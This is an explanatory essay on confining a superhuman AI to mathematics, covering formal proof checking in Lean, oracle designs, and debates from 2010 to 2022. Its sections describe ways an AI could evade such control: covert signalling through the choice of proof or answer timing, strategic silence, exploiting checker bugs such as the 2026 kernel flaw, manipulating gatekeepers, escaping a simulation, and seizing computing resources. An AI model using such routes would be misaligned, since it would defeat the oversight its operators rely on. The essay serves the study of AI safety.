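# Mathematics-only superintelligence as a safe use of powerful AI

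## What it means to confine an AI to mathematics

Mathematics-only superintelligence is a proposal to build an AI system far better at mathematics than the best humans and have it do only mathematics. It responds to a general worry about superintelligence, which is that an AI that greatly exceeded human ability might pursue aims its builders never intended, and people might be unable to stop it. Pure mathematics seems to offer a way to use such ability without that danger. A theorem about prime numbers is not about people, power stations or computers, and proving it seems to leave the world much as it was. A program can also check an answer in mathematics, unlike in medicine or politics, so people don't have to trust whoever produced it.

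In the strongest form of the proposal, a mathematician writes a statement in a formal language, and a machine looks for a proof. The machine has no network connection, has learned only from mathematics, and has finding proofs as its only goal. A small checking program, written by people, rejects anything that is not a valid proof of the statement. The operators then read the proof or, in the most cautious variant, learn only that a proof exists and destroy it. The checker would still reject an invalid proof if the training went wrong. If the checker itself had a fault, a system that had never come across human beings would still have little idea how to use the fault against them.

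### Formal proof and Lean

A proof in a journal is an argument in ordinary language, with gaps that a competent reader fills in. In a formal proof, every step follows by fixed rules from axioms, definitions and earlier results, so a program can check it. Many recent AI provers, including Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, write their proofs in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant that uses one notation for definitions, statements, proofs and ordinary programs.

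Take the statement that the sum of two even numbers is even, a worked example in Lean's own tutorial, *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, adapted here. Someone first has to spell out what "even" means. The system then receives this:

```lean
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

theorem sum_of_evens (m n : Nat) (hm : IsEven m) (hn : IsEven n) :
    IsEven (m + n) :=
```

The definition makes a natural number n even if there exists some k with n = 2k. The theorem takes two natural numbers m and n, an assumption `hm` that m is even and an assumption `hn` that n is even, and claims that m + n is even. The system also has Lean's library of results that people have already proved. Its job is to supply whatever should follow the last `:=`, for example:

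```lean
  match hm, hn with
  | ⟨j, hj⟩, ⟨k, hk⟩ => ⟨j + k, by rw [hj, hk, Nat.mul_add]⟩
```

The `match` step takes the assumptions that m and n are even and extracts numbers j and k with m = 2j and n = 2k. The proof then gives j + k as the number whose double is m + n. The `rw` ("rewrite") step proves this by replacing m and n with 2j and 2k, then applying the library's rule for multiplying out a bracket, which gives 2j + 2k = 2(j + k).

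Lean checks proofs by checking types. A type is the label that tells a programming language whether a value is, say, a number or text. Lean treats every statement as a type and every proof of it as a value of that type. A proof that 6 is even is a pair consisting of the number 3 and a proof that 6 = 2 × 3. The theorem above is then a function that, given the pairs for 4 and 6, returns the number 5 with a proof that 10 = 2 × 5. Lean's kernel, the small core program on which everything else depends, works out the type of the submitted proof and accepts the proof only if that type matches the statement. The check does not depend on how anyone found the proof. The tutorial gives a long proof and a short one for this theorem, and the kernel accepts both. Lean's slides of June 2026 also list several independent kernels, whose disagreements expose bugs that a single kernel would miss.

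### Oracle AI

The proposal descends from Oracle AI, an older idea for an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* entry credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined ways of controlling such a system and concluded that even this narrow approach presents considerable challenges. Much of the difficulty is that a superintelligent Oracle could exploit the hopes and weaknesses of the person reading its answers to gain more freedom. In *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, Sarma and Hay (2017) narrowed the idea to what they called math oracles, components that a person or a larger AI consults only on mathematics. They saw computer algebra systems such as Mathematica as primitive examples, and wanted researchers to combine them with theorem provers so that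 people could rely on the answers. They did not think restricting an oracle to mathematics was enough. A flaw in a math oracle may be harmless while people use it only for mathematics, but a larger AI containing the oracle could exploit the flaw to give its user answers that are hard to verify.

### Four ways to confine a system

"Confined to mathematics" can describe what people ask of a system, what it learned from, what it values or what it can send out. People debating the idea often treat these as the same restriction, but they protect against different things.

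Confining the task is the easiest and weakest way to confine an AI to mathematics. Anyone who asks a general-purpose chatbot for a proof confines only its task, and only for that request. The model has still learned from text about chemistry, law and computer networks, it can still reply in free prose, and the next user can ask it for something different.

Confining the training data means training the system only on mathematics. *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System* (2026) describes an agent that starts from the bare rules of propositional logic, the logic of words like "not" and "if", with no theorem library, human proofs, ordinary language or practice problems. It searches for proofs, treats the formulas it reaches along the way as candidate theorems, and builds a library from them for later proofs. The researchers used human-written problems only to test it.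 The protection comes from the system's ignorance of everything outside mathematics. The example suggests how much capability this approach can sacrifice, because propositional logic is very far from research mathematics. Confining the training data also doesn't restrict what the system is connected to, so an operator could still give this agent internet access.

Confining the goal means that the system values proofs and nothing else. Such a system could still act outside mathematics. If it wanted only to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread out, but had read the whole internet and controlled a bank account, it might buy computers to help with the proof. This kind of confinement is also the hardest to verify, because developers can reward a system for proofs during training without knowing what the trained system values.

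Confining an AI's output means that only a proof, or something smaller, leaves the machine. This does not require the AI to have the right goals, as Paul Christiano showed with a thought experiment in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). A genie far cleverer than all human scientists hates its owner and sits in a bottle behind a filter, which passes only valid solutions to a set problem, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Only mathematics comes out, although the genie cares nothing for it. Christiano did not think this filter safe, because a theorem may have many valid proofs and the genie's choice among them can carry a hidden threat or lure. The theorem about even numbers, for example, has two proofs in Lean's tutorial, so a choice between them conveys one bit. A choice among a million valid proofs conveys about twenty bits, and a long proof allows vastly more variants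 than that.

Under a stricter filter, the checker discards the proof and reports only whether it received a valid one. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* describes this arrangement, which other writers call a provability oracle. A "yes" is as reliable as the checker, but a "no" could mean either that the system found no proof or that it withheld one.

Christiano hoped to rebuild a whole proof out of such bits. Using a fresh genie for each question, the owner would ask whether a proof of length 1 exists, then length 2, and so on. Once the shortest length was known, the owner would ask whether a proof of that length begins with 0 or 1, then what comes next. The result is the alphabetically first of the shortest proofs, so no genie has chosen it. But the method needs every genie to produce a proof whenever it can. Commenters objected that the genies might all stay silent about the clean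 proofs and respond only when a proof carried their message. Christiano resisted this objection at first, then added a note to the post saying that the scheme does not work at all. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* treats such strategic silence as a potentially fatal obstacle.

### What a checked proof establishes

A checked proof establishes the statement exactly as written, and only if the checker is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of something false. Lean's reference manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means. If the definition of `IsEven` above had mistakenly used 3 instead of 2, the same proof would pass unchanged, but it would establish a fact about multiples of three. Jason Rute's *A better Lean checker* (2025) gives a more deceptive example, in which one line redefines "+" on the natural numbers as multiplication and the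 next proves that 1 + 0 = 0. Lean's standard checks accept the proof, correctly in a sense, since 1 × 0 is 0.

Soundness is the more troubling condition if the prover might be hostile, because building a Lean proof runs programs. The `rw` step runs a small one, and a submitted proof may include others, which can do anything on the computer that builds the file. Lean's developers therefore recommend a tool called comparator for high-risk cases, and the manual includes "unaligned AI" among them. Comparator builds the proof in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the machine, then exports the bare proof and replays it outside the sandbox through either the kernel or an independent checker, or both. It also compares the proved statement with the one that people wrote in a trusted file.

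In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about sequences of whole numbers, and Lean accepted it. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, explained in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* (2026) that the file exploited a missing check in the kernel that let an attacker prove anything. The exploit worked even through comparator, according to Lean's release note of 28 July 2026. The file also passed a week-old version of nanoda, the main independent checker, because of a second, unrelated bug. Days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found a different kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, but that bug couldn't be used to get past comparator, according to Lean's release note of 22 July 2026.

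These faults were in the code, and the underlying logic was sound. De Moura's team pushed a fix within an hour of the report, and an up-to-date nanoda would have caught the false proof. Even so, one person using the AI of 2026 got a false theorem past two separately written checkers, and the proposal depends on a checker withstanding a much more capable AI. Proving the checker correct would help. *Lean4Lean* (2024) did this for parts of the kernel and found a soundness bug, but its own checker also had the July 2026 fault, because it copied that part of the original. The kernel is not the only weak point, either. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), from the security firm Trail of Bits, used a fault in how Lean splits strings of text to make Lean put its mark of approval beside a bogus proof.

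### The four premises

For the proposal to succeed, four things have to be true of the same system.

1. Mathematics needs no world model, that is, no internal representation of the physical and social world and of the system's own place in it. Confining the training data only makes sense on this premise. If superhuman mathematics turns out to require human text, with all that such text reveals about people and computers, the builders have to give up the protection of ignorance.

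2. Mathematics needs no agency directed at the world. Agency here means choosing actions for their expected effect on an outcome, and a prover plainly has some of it within the proof: it tries a lemma because the lemma should bring the end closer. The premise is that this planning stays there, and never extends to getting more computing time or to influencing the people who set the problems.

3. Mathematical results do little to the world. This depends heavily on who writes the statements. *Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* counts cracking cryptographic systems and finding software vulnerabilities among the things a formally confined system could clearly do.

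4. A system so confined is still worth building. For some writers on AI risk the standard is a pivotal act, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a use of AI large enough to end the danger from other advanced AI. Others would settle for a great deal of new mathematics.

The last two premises are in tension. Releasing one bit instead of a proof makes the system safer largely because its answers are less informative, and a customer who wants a design, a cure or an idea for a new theory learns very little from a "yes". A defender of the proposal therefore has to find results that are valuable enough to justify the system but too weak to do serious damage if misused.

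## Early objections from goals and computing resources, to 2012

Long before anyone had built a strong theorem prover, writers on AI disputed the premise that an AI could do mathematics without trying to affect the world. They imagined an AI whose only goal was mathematical and argued that this goal would give it a reason to take over computers, power stations and eventually everything else.

### Where the Riemann example comes from

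In the usual version of the story, an AI asked to settle the Riemann hypothesis seizes the Earth's resources to build computers for the job. Writers often credit this to Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, but there is little evidence for the attribution. Minsky (1984), in his epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names*, warned about goal-achieving programs that make themselves ever more powerful. Luke Muehlhauser's *Minsky on AI risk in the 80s and 90s* dates the original text to 1983. Minsky thought a slight accident of careless design would be enough for such machines to put their goals ahead of ours. The examples in his epilogue come from fiction, such as robots that protect people from themselves, and none involves mathematics or acquiring resources.

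The closest match is Eric Drexler's recollection, in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), of a conversation in about 1990 with Minsky, who was then chairing Drexler's doctoral committee. Minsky remarked that a machine trying to play perfect chess might turn everything in the universe into computers to do so. If Drexler's memory was reliable after 25 years, Minsky probably did have the idea by then, but the problem Drexler remembered was chess.

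The earliest version with the Riemann hypothesis that is easy to find is in Yudkowsky's *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). He called it the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. An AI asked to solve the problem turns all the matter in the solar system into "computronium", matter arranged for computing, and exterminates humanity in the process. Yudkowsky didn't mention Minsky, and the AI Alignment Forum's entry *Riemann hypothesis catastrophe* lists Minsky only as a possible source. Nick Bostrom used the example under the same name in *Superintelligence* (2014), where the AI also converts the bodies of the people who wanted the answer.

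Yudkowsky saw two ways for the catastrophe to happen and thought the first unlikely. In it, the AI cares about people and wants the proof only because somebody asked for it, but it destroys the solar system because it fails to notice that this would harm that person and everyone else. He argued that an AI clever enough to rebuild the solar system would be clever enough to see the problem, and that its builders would have seen many smaller mistakes of the same kind in the laboratory first.

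In the other case, the builders make the proof the AI's final goal, perhaps its only one. Yudkowsky thought this would take extraordinary stupidity. People want a proof for some further reason, which this goal leaves out. It also leaves out that someone should be alive to hear the answer, and that nobody wants it badly enough to kill six billion people. He added that subtler forms of the mistake were common among people who hoped to control AI or to build tools instead of minds.

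That second case is a mathematics-only system with nothing confined except its goal. Confining the goal removes any interest the AI might have had in harming people, but also any interest in avoiding harm to them.

### The resource argument

The example is based on a general claim that some things are worth pursuing as a means to almost any final goal. Yudkowsky called these instrumental goals convergent subgoals. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* (2014), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, relies on the claim and credits Stephen Omohundro's 2008 work with the observation that more resources help with nearly all goals.

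The argument for a mathematical goal is that an AI trying to prove a theorem is more likely to succeed with more computing power, because it can try more lines of attack. It therefore has a reason to acquire computing power and whatever it needs to get and keep it, such as money, electricity, raw materials and freedom from people who might switch it off.

A made-up formula shows how far this reasoning goes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that

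chance of proof = 1 − exp(−c/c₀)

where c is the computing power used and c₀ is a constant that is larger for harder theorems. This is the curve that results if every small unit of computing has the same tiny chance of hitting on a proof.

| Computing power used | Chance of proof |
|---|---|
| c₀ | 63% |
| 3c₀ | 95% |
| 5c₀ | 99.3% |
| 10c₀ | 99.995% |

The returns diminish quickly, with a doubling of computing power from 5c₀ to 10c₀ adding only about 0.7 percentage points to the chance of a proof. But the chance keeps rising, so an AI whose only goal is to maximise it always prefers more computing power. Yudkowsky made the same point without a formula. Converting the whole solar system might bring only an extremely small gain, but that is enough if nothing in the AI's goal favours leaving the solar system as it is.

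This also suggests repairing the goal by adding a penalty for the resources the AI uses. Say the AI loses one hundredth of the value of the proof for every c₀ of computing power it uses. Its best choice is then to use about 4.6c₀, which gives a 99% chance of success. Beyond that point, the penalty for extra computing outweighs the expected gain. But the penalty covers only what the builders thought of. If they penalize the use of computing power but not the heating of a river to cool the machines, the AI has no reason to avoid heating the river.

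A theorem stays proved once it has been proved, which ought to make proving one a safer goal for an AI. Yudkowsky observed that the usual instrumental goals, such as survival, assume a final goal that the AI must keep protecting, or could at least serve better by continuing to exist. Some goals are "once-off", meaning that no later event can undo them once the AI has achieved them, and the AI then has no further use for its own existence. He was unsure whether such an AI would then fall idle, pursue a leftover subgoal, or act at random.

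The seemingly once-off goal of proving the Riemann hypothesis offers no protection until the AI finds a proof, which may never happen. The hypothesis could be false, or true but unprovable from the usual axioms. An AI with this goal that can't rule out a proof would still estimate that one more computer would help a little.

### An AI that is satisfied, and a program that doesn't choose

One possible fix is to ask for less, by having the AI accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of a proof. On the illustrative curve, this AI needs 3c₀, and if it already has that much, it has no reason to seek more.

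This is less reassuring for harder theorems. If the AI's own machines supply only a tenth of c₀, its chance of success is under 10%, and reaching 95% would take about thirty times the computing power it has. Until it reaches that level, it has the same incentive to acquire computing power as the AI that always wants more. Superhuman mathematics is meant for such hard problems. Even an AI content with 95% might choose to seize every computer on Earth, since that plan also gives at least a 95% chance and the AI might think of it first.

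A different design avoids the question. An ordinary program could take a formal statement, try candidate proofs in a fixed order, and stop when it has used a set amount of computing power. It would print the first valid proof or report that it found none. If the operators set the budget at c₀, the program would fail 37% of the time. With 2c₀ it would fail 14% of the time, but the program never compares the two budgets. It computes an output from an input, as a calculator does, and has no goal that the extra computing power would serve.

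So the resource argument applies to an AI that chooses actions based on how much they raise the chance of finding a proof, not to every system that produces proofs. Someone who writes the search by hand can tell which kind of system they have built. This is harder to tell with a trained system, because training might produce a learned optimiser, which is an internal search with its own objective.

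### What the argument has to assume

To seize the Earth, the AI in the story needs a goal about the world. "Prove the Riemann hypothesis" can be such a goal, even though it sounds like one about numbers, if it means that some real machine should find a proof. Buying another machine makes that more likely, but it doesn't change whether a valid proof exists.

The AI also needs to know that it runs on a computer, that there are other computers, and that it could get hold of them. An AI given only axioms and theorems might do better with more computing power but not know that more was available.

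The AI also needs some means to act. A network connection would be enough, and a person who reads its messages might be too. Yudkowsky tested whether a person would be enough by playing a boxed AI in text conversations, with other people as gatekeepers who would win $10 if they kept him in. *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI* reports that he talked his way out in three of five games. These results show that a text channel is not obviously safe, though five games for small stakes can't show how often a real guard would give in. An AI that can send out only formal proofs has far fewer ways to influence people. Paul Christiano's 2010 scheme for obtaining proofs from a hostile AI tried to restrict the AI in this way, but he later withdrew the scheme.

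An AI with the goal, knowledge and means to seize computers would still do so only if that improved its chance of finding a proof. Suppose a successful takeover would make a proof practically certain, and a failed one would get the AI shut down with no proof. An AI with 3c₀ expects to find a proof 95% of the time without a takeover, so it should attempt one only if the attempt is more than 95% likely to work. With c₀ the threshold drops to 63%, and with a tenth of c₀ to just under 10%. On these invented numbers, a weak AI with an easy theorem would behave well out of self-interest. The danger grows as the theorem gets harder and as the AI gets better at takeovers, so it would be high for a superintelligence working on the great open problems.

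The ways of confining a system described earlier target different assumptions about the AI. Confining the training data limits what it knows, confining the output limits what it can do, and confining the goal should keep it from having a goal about the world. But finding a proof is an event in the world, so an AI whose goal is for a proof to be found still has a goal about the world. Some people therefore tried to state a goal that was entirely about mathematics.

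### Goals and beliefs about a mathematical structure

One attempt appeared in March 2011 in *The Friendly AI Game*, a LessWrong thread in which players proposed goals for a superhuman AI and others tried to show how each would end in disaster. One player suggested an Oracle whose only goal was to give correct yes-or-no answers to questions in a formal language. Replies drawn from the Riemann story objected that the Oracle would turn the solar system into computronium to work out a hard answer, or would alter human beings so that they asked easy questions as fast as possible.

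A commenter called Cousin_it proposed putting the AI inside a simulated universe such as the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule about their neighbours. The AI's goal would be to spell out the answer to a formal question at a particular place on the grid. Its operators would run the simulation for many steps, stop it and read the answer.

Another player objected that the AI might break out without realising it. It would regard whatever it found outside as an odd hidden feature of the grid, much as people exploit quantum mechanics without thinking they have left their universe. Cousin_it answered that the AI's starting beliefs would be stricter, amounting to "this mathematical structure is all that exists", and would assign zero probability to hidden features.

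The difference matters because everything that happens on an ideal grid follows from the starting pattern and the rule, just as the millionth digit of pi follows from the definition of pi. A goal about that grid is therefore a goal about a mathematical object. The AI inside may still try to gain computing power, and may well fill the whole grid with simulated computers. But it would look for that power in the grid's cells and have no use for the machine in the laboratory, because its model of the world contains no laboratory.

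The other players looked for ways the real world could still affect what the AI saw. A cosmic ray might flip a bit in the real computer and break the grid's rule where the AI could notice. One player thought the AI might then connect this with its oddly specific goal, wonder why it had that goal, and conclude that somebody outside had built it. Others thought a single glitch was too little evidence for another universe, and that the operators could compute every cell twice and halt if the results disagreed.

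The prior helps less here than it first seems to. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, a hypothesis that starts with probability zero stays at zero. That keeps the outside world out of the AI's beliefs as long as the grid follows its rules. But a broken rule also has probability zero under the only hypothesis the AI accepts, and applying the formula would then mean dividing zero by zero. What the AI would do next depends on design details that the proposal left open, so the scheme needs the double-checking of cells.

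A different worry was that the AI might build helpers to work on the problem. Its builders would have confined only the original AI's beliefs, so a helper with different beliefs could discover the real world, overthrow the original AI and pursue its own aims. The AI might also fill the grid with copies of itself that could suffer. Both problems could arise without a hardware fault.

Somebody also suggested a safeguard in case the AI escaped from the simulation. The AI would get its reward for solving a mathematical problem inside the simulation, but the builders would leave an easy way for an escaped AI to collect the maximum reward and shut down. Critics pointed out that the difficulty of escaping would have to be exactly right. If escape were easy, the AI would escape at once, collect the reward and do no mathematics. If it were hard, the AI might suspect that the reward existed and devote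 itself to finding it, causing the side effects that the simulation was supposed to prevent.

### "Merely a theorem prover"

The most damaging reply to Cousin_it was about usefulness rather than escape. A critic wrote in *The Friendly AI Game* that an AI that answers formal questions and knows nothing of the outside world sounds more like a theorem prover than a strong AI, and asked how it could do any of the jobs that people want a strong AI for.

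Cousin_it answered that a mind in a simulated universe can be as intelligent as one in the real world. Its owner can't ask it to feed hungry children, but can ask for other valuable things, such as short proofs of theorems and a fast algorithm for SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The critics accepted that it might be a very good theorem prover. But they considered it a narrow AI, however clever, because without information about the world it could not translate a book from English into Finnish, explain how to make a lot of money, or work out what humanity would want on reflection.

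This raised the question of why an owner who wants only proofs and algorithms would build an agent in a simulated universe. A plain theorem prover would give the same kind of answer, and it would surely not be conscious, so nobody would need to worry about suffering copies. One critic allowed that experience of an uncertain world might help a mind handle uncertainty in mathematics. But Cousin_it's AI would know its universe completely from the start, so it would not get that experience.

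Cousin_it defended the agent by arguing that it could improve itself and so surpass the theorem provers of the time. The reply was that a theorem prover can do this too, by writing a provably better prover and handing control to it. The remaining defence was mostly that the approach was elegant, because a simulated universe gives an exact meaning to words like "action" and "goal" and can include the AI's own description.

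The critics had the better case on this narrower point. The simulated universe was meant to make an agent safe, but nobody in the exchange showed that an agent was necessary. If one isn't, the fixed-budget program gives the same protection with fewer ways to fail. But a superhuman prover might need to be an agent in order to plan its own improvement. In that case, the resource argument would apply even if builders called their system a theorem prover, and they would need something like Cousin_it's strict beliefs. The question couldn't be settled in 2011 because no strong prover of either kind existed.

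### Restricting what an Oracle hears about

In 2012, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom started instead with an Oracle that might know a great deal and asked how its keepers could limit it. Several of the measures they considered are relevant to an Oracle restricted to one subject, though they were not writing about mathematics in particular. A companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, briefly describes these measures.

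Such an Oracle receives less information than a general one, but they doubted that this offered much protection. They ranked limiting the input below two other precautions, resetting the Oracle after every run and running it on nested virtual machines. They thought a superintelligence could deduce a huge amount from any question, and they explained why using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. Nobody can compute it in general, but a superintelligence would estimate it better than people can. It would therefore find patterns in a question that its keepers did not know were there, and the keepers could not measure how much information they had revealed.

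They did allow an exception for "certain closed situations". A single statement in a formal language is probably closer to one of these than a question in English about medicine or politics. But someone chose the statement, and that choice still carries some information about the outside world. A long run of questions about factoring numbers of one particular size, for example, would suggest that somebody was using such numbers for something. Resetting the Oracle between questions would help, since it could not then compare them. They thought the nested machines were most useful for a highly technical Oracle that gets highly technical questions, so these machines seem well suited to a mathematical one.

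Restricting the answers is more promising, though they saw limits there too. An Oracle that can say only "yes", "no" or "undetermined" would need far longer to persuade anyone, but it could still steer human development through what it chose to reveal. To catch a dishonest Oracle, they suggested asking questions that people could answer themselves given enough time, then checking a random sample of its answers. Mathematics improves on this because a program can check every proof.

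Their discussion of rules exposes a conflict in mathematics-only designs. A rule such as "stay in the box" means nothing to an Oracle that doesn't know what the box is. To follow it, the Oracle would need a sound grasp of space and time, of where it is, of what counts as a copy of itself, and of what its actions cause. Confining the training data is supposed to keep nearly all of this knowledge from it. Builders who rely on the AI's ignorance therefore can't also rely on it to obey rules about the world, and if it learns about the world anyway, they have no such rules to fall back on.

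## Whether a safe theorem prover would be useful, 2015 to 2022

The 2011 complaint that a safely confined AI would be only a theorem prover grew into a general objection to confining AI. Yudkowsky argued that each restriction that makes an AI safer also removes a use people wanted it for. In his view, a prover restricted enough to be safe would not help against the danger from other AIs.

Yudkowsky made the case in *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle*, a conversation between Alice, who wants to build an AI that only answers questions, and Bob, who doubts that this helps. The title refers to Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, a standard set of axioms from which mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics. The page is an unfinished draft, and roughly its second half is only a rough sketch. It is undated but probably from 2015 or soon after, because it comes from Arbital, an explanatory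 website that Yudkowsky helped to start in about 2015, and Bob seems to refer to a theorem from 2014.

### What Alice gives up

Bob first replies that an Oracle, an AI built only to answer questions, is safe only if its builders get its goals right, which is hard. He then compares it with a Genie, an AI that acts in the world. A Genie that built its own nanotechnology could protect people from other superintelligent AIs, at least for a while, but an Oracle would lack most of that ability. As an invented example, if builders had a 10% chance of making a Genie safely and a safe Genie would end the danger, an Oracle they were certain to make safely would be the better bet only if it had more than a 10% chance of ending the danger. An Oracle could match the Genie by writing the code for one, but Bob points out that this Oracle would be no easier to build safely than the Genie.

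Alice responds by making the Oracle safer.

| Alice's restriction | What the AI loses | Bob's reply |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed chamber on the Moon with one radio link | Every means of acting except its answers | The currents in its transistors affect the radio waves that leave the chamber |
| Three layers of simulation, and no facts about its hardware | The knowledge it would need to control those waves | It can manipulate the person who reads the answers |
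| No facts about human beings | The knowledge it would need to manipulate them | It may deduce a great deal from its own code |
| Answers of only a few bits | Room to persuade anyone | The timing of an answer carries information |
| Answers at a fixed time | The use of timing as a signal | Nobody can do anything interesting with a few bits |

The timing objection is serious. If the operators could tell a thousand different delays apart, a yes-or-no answer would carry about ten more bits than it seemed to.

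With a few bits, Alice would ask which of two policies is better for getting the world out of danger from AI. But nobody can check the answer, and a hostile AI could pick the policy that makes a hostile successor more likely. Alice thinks it would have no reason to, because it can't make a deal with an AI that doesn't exist yet. Bob says it can, and that "we have proof thereof".

He probably means a theorem that Yudkowsky and five colleagues published in 2014. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains it with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The players are programs that can read each other's source code. One of them, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate without exchanging a message,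 even though each seems to have to wait for the other. Ordinary arithmetic can prove that if a proof of their cooperation exists, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, if arithmetic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can prove the statement. So a proof of their cooperation exists, and both FairBots find it and cooperate.

This is weaker support than Bob's wording suggests. The theorem requires each program to read the other's code, and an Oracle can't read the code of a machine that nobody has built. Still, Alice can't rule out such cooperation, and her question about policies depends on ruling it out.

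Her last design, a provability oracle, does not require trusting the AI. People choose the theorems in advance, the AI produces proofs in ZF, and a verifier outputs 1 or 0 before thermite destroys it. Bob agrees that the complete system "might actually work" but says it is useless.

### Finding theorems and proving them

Alice suggests asking whether ZF can prove the Riemann hypothesis. Bob asks how that would save the world. She answers that it could advance mathematics in general, and he says people defend any exciting project this way, by saying it adds something to a big pool. Alice calls this unfair, because the system could take mathematics further than people could in two hundred years.

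Bob replies that for researchers at MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky worked, most of the work was thinking up theorems. They very rarely knew exactly which theorem they wanted without also knowing whether it was true, and when this did happen, it never lasted more than about a week. If they had always had Alice's box, Bob says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but their own would be ahead by only a week or a month.

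This is one institute's experience, and it may understate how useful the box would be. Researchers who can't prove hard theorems have little reason to spend months stating them precisely, but they might work differently with a reliable prover. One test of a definition is whether the right consequences follow from it, and a researcher with Alice's box could try twenty definitions of a trustworthy agent in an afternoon and keep the ones that passed. Somebody would still have to think of the definitions and the consequences, so Bob's point holds, though less strongly.

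Alice next proposes letting the AI suggest theorems too. It might, for example, show MIRI the form of a "tiling agent", an agent that can build successors that keep its goals, generation after generation. Bob fears such a design would contain a hidden trick that let the AI take over. He lists some traps his field already knew of, including blackmail and Pascal's mugging, in which a tiny chance of an enormous payoff dominates an agent's decisions.

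When the AI proposes the design, the verifier no longer protects anyone, because it checks only that a theorem follows from the axioms. Suppose the AI proves that every successor to an agent of its design will keep the original goal. That theorem can be true even if the agent gives in to blackmail. The AI can also convey more information this way. When people choose the statement to be proved, they receive one bit, but a proposal of 1,000 characters from a 64-character alphabet can carry 6,000 bits, all chosen by the AI, and AI designers will study it for ideas.

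A comment on Arbital's *Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle* hints at a middle course. The commenter noted that a box that detects provable theorems is about as powerful as a good solver for SAT, the problem of satisfying a logical formula. A user can recover a whole solution from such a solver one bit at a time, much as Christiano hoped to recover a proof. People could extract a design this way without letting the AI choose among designs. But the method fails, as Christiano's did, if the AI sometimes stays silent on purpose, and it works only if somebody can already write down, as a formula, what makes a design acceptable.

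### Mathematical oracles as parts

Bob judges the prover by whether it could, on its own, end the danger from AI. Sarma and Hay set a much lower standard for their math oracles, which only had to be reliable parts of a larger system. They described their projects as concrete and achievable, and said some were suited to undergraduates.

They had ordinary faults in mind. For example, one computer algebra system they describe gives the integral of xⁿ as xⁿ⁺¹/(n+1). That is correct for every n except −1, where the formula divides by zero and the true answer is ln x. A student might notice the error, but an AI that used the formula early in a long calculation might not, and everything after that step would be unreliable. Theorem provers don't make this kind of mistake, but those available at the time were weak at routine algebra.

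Sarma and Hay's example of combining a theorem prover with a computer algebra system is a proof that n⁵ ≤ 5ⁿ for every whole number n from 5 upwards. The theorem prover, Isabelle, sets up the induction. The claim holds for n = 5, and it remains to show that if it holds for a number x, it also holds for x + 1. This requires multiplying out (x+1)⁵, which the algebra system, Maple, does easily. When x is 5 or more, the result is less than 2.5x⁵. If x⁵ ≤ 5ˣ, this is less than 5 × 5ˣ, which equals 5ˣ⁺¹. Neither program could complete the proof alone. The combination is only as trustworthy as Maple's algebra, so Sarma and Hay suggested flagging the steps that relied on it and attaching a rough measure of confidence to each.

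Sarma and Hay also hoped that math oracles would help researchers prove that other parts of an AI work as intended. Such proofs were rare because they are often harder to construct than the software itself, and industry mostly reserved them for hardware and for programs whose failure would be very costly. A superhuman prover would make them much easier to construct. Bob could fairly call this one more contribution to the pool, and Sarma and Hay never claimed otherwise.

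### The search for a pivotal theorem

In a debate with the AI researcher Richard Ngo published in November 2021, Yudkowsky said that if an AI could save the world merely by proving theorems, without having to explain them to people, this would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue". He added that he wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody. *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* quotes the debate at length.

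As an example of what he was looking for, he imagined aliens promising to hand over an aligned superintelligence, one that pursues what people actually want, in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a hard problem about whole numbers. That would offer a plausible way to reach safety, because an AI might find the proof through wide memory and deep search without understanding mathematics as people do. He thought human mathematicians use more general reasoning than that, but he didn't rule out a prover that worked differently.

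No such aliens exist, however, and no known theorem could fill their role. In Ngo and Yudkowsky's *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*, Yudkowsky was "pretty fine" with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before the world ended, but not with the idea of one designing nanomachinery that proteins could help to build. He called these different orders of problem and thought it no coincidence that only the second had a path to pivotal impact. If he is right, the search for a safe and pivotal theorem is nearly hopeless, because the features that make a task powerful enough also make it dangerous.

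*Pivotal acts from Math AIs*, posted by the LessWrong user azsantosk in April 2022, tried to find a path anyway. The AI would output only machine-readable proofs, though it would also need to be strong in computer science. Its owners would use it to make a very large amount of money in finance, materials science, nuclear energy or another field where proofs might be valuable. An earlier version of the plan, for a more general Oracle, aimed to make $100 billion or more. The money would fund an international intelligence agency that watched for dangerous AI research, and the prover would help the agency attack widely used cryptography and find unknown software flaws. Finally, the agency would persuade governments and companies to accept a ban.

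In the post, Azsantosk put the annual budgets of the NSA and the CIA, two American intelligence agencies, at $10 billion and $15 billion. On those figures, $100 billion would fund an agency as large as both combined for four years. Azsantosk admitted having thought much less about the last stage, in which states have to agree to a ban and limit the computing power available for AI.

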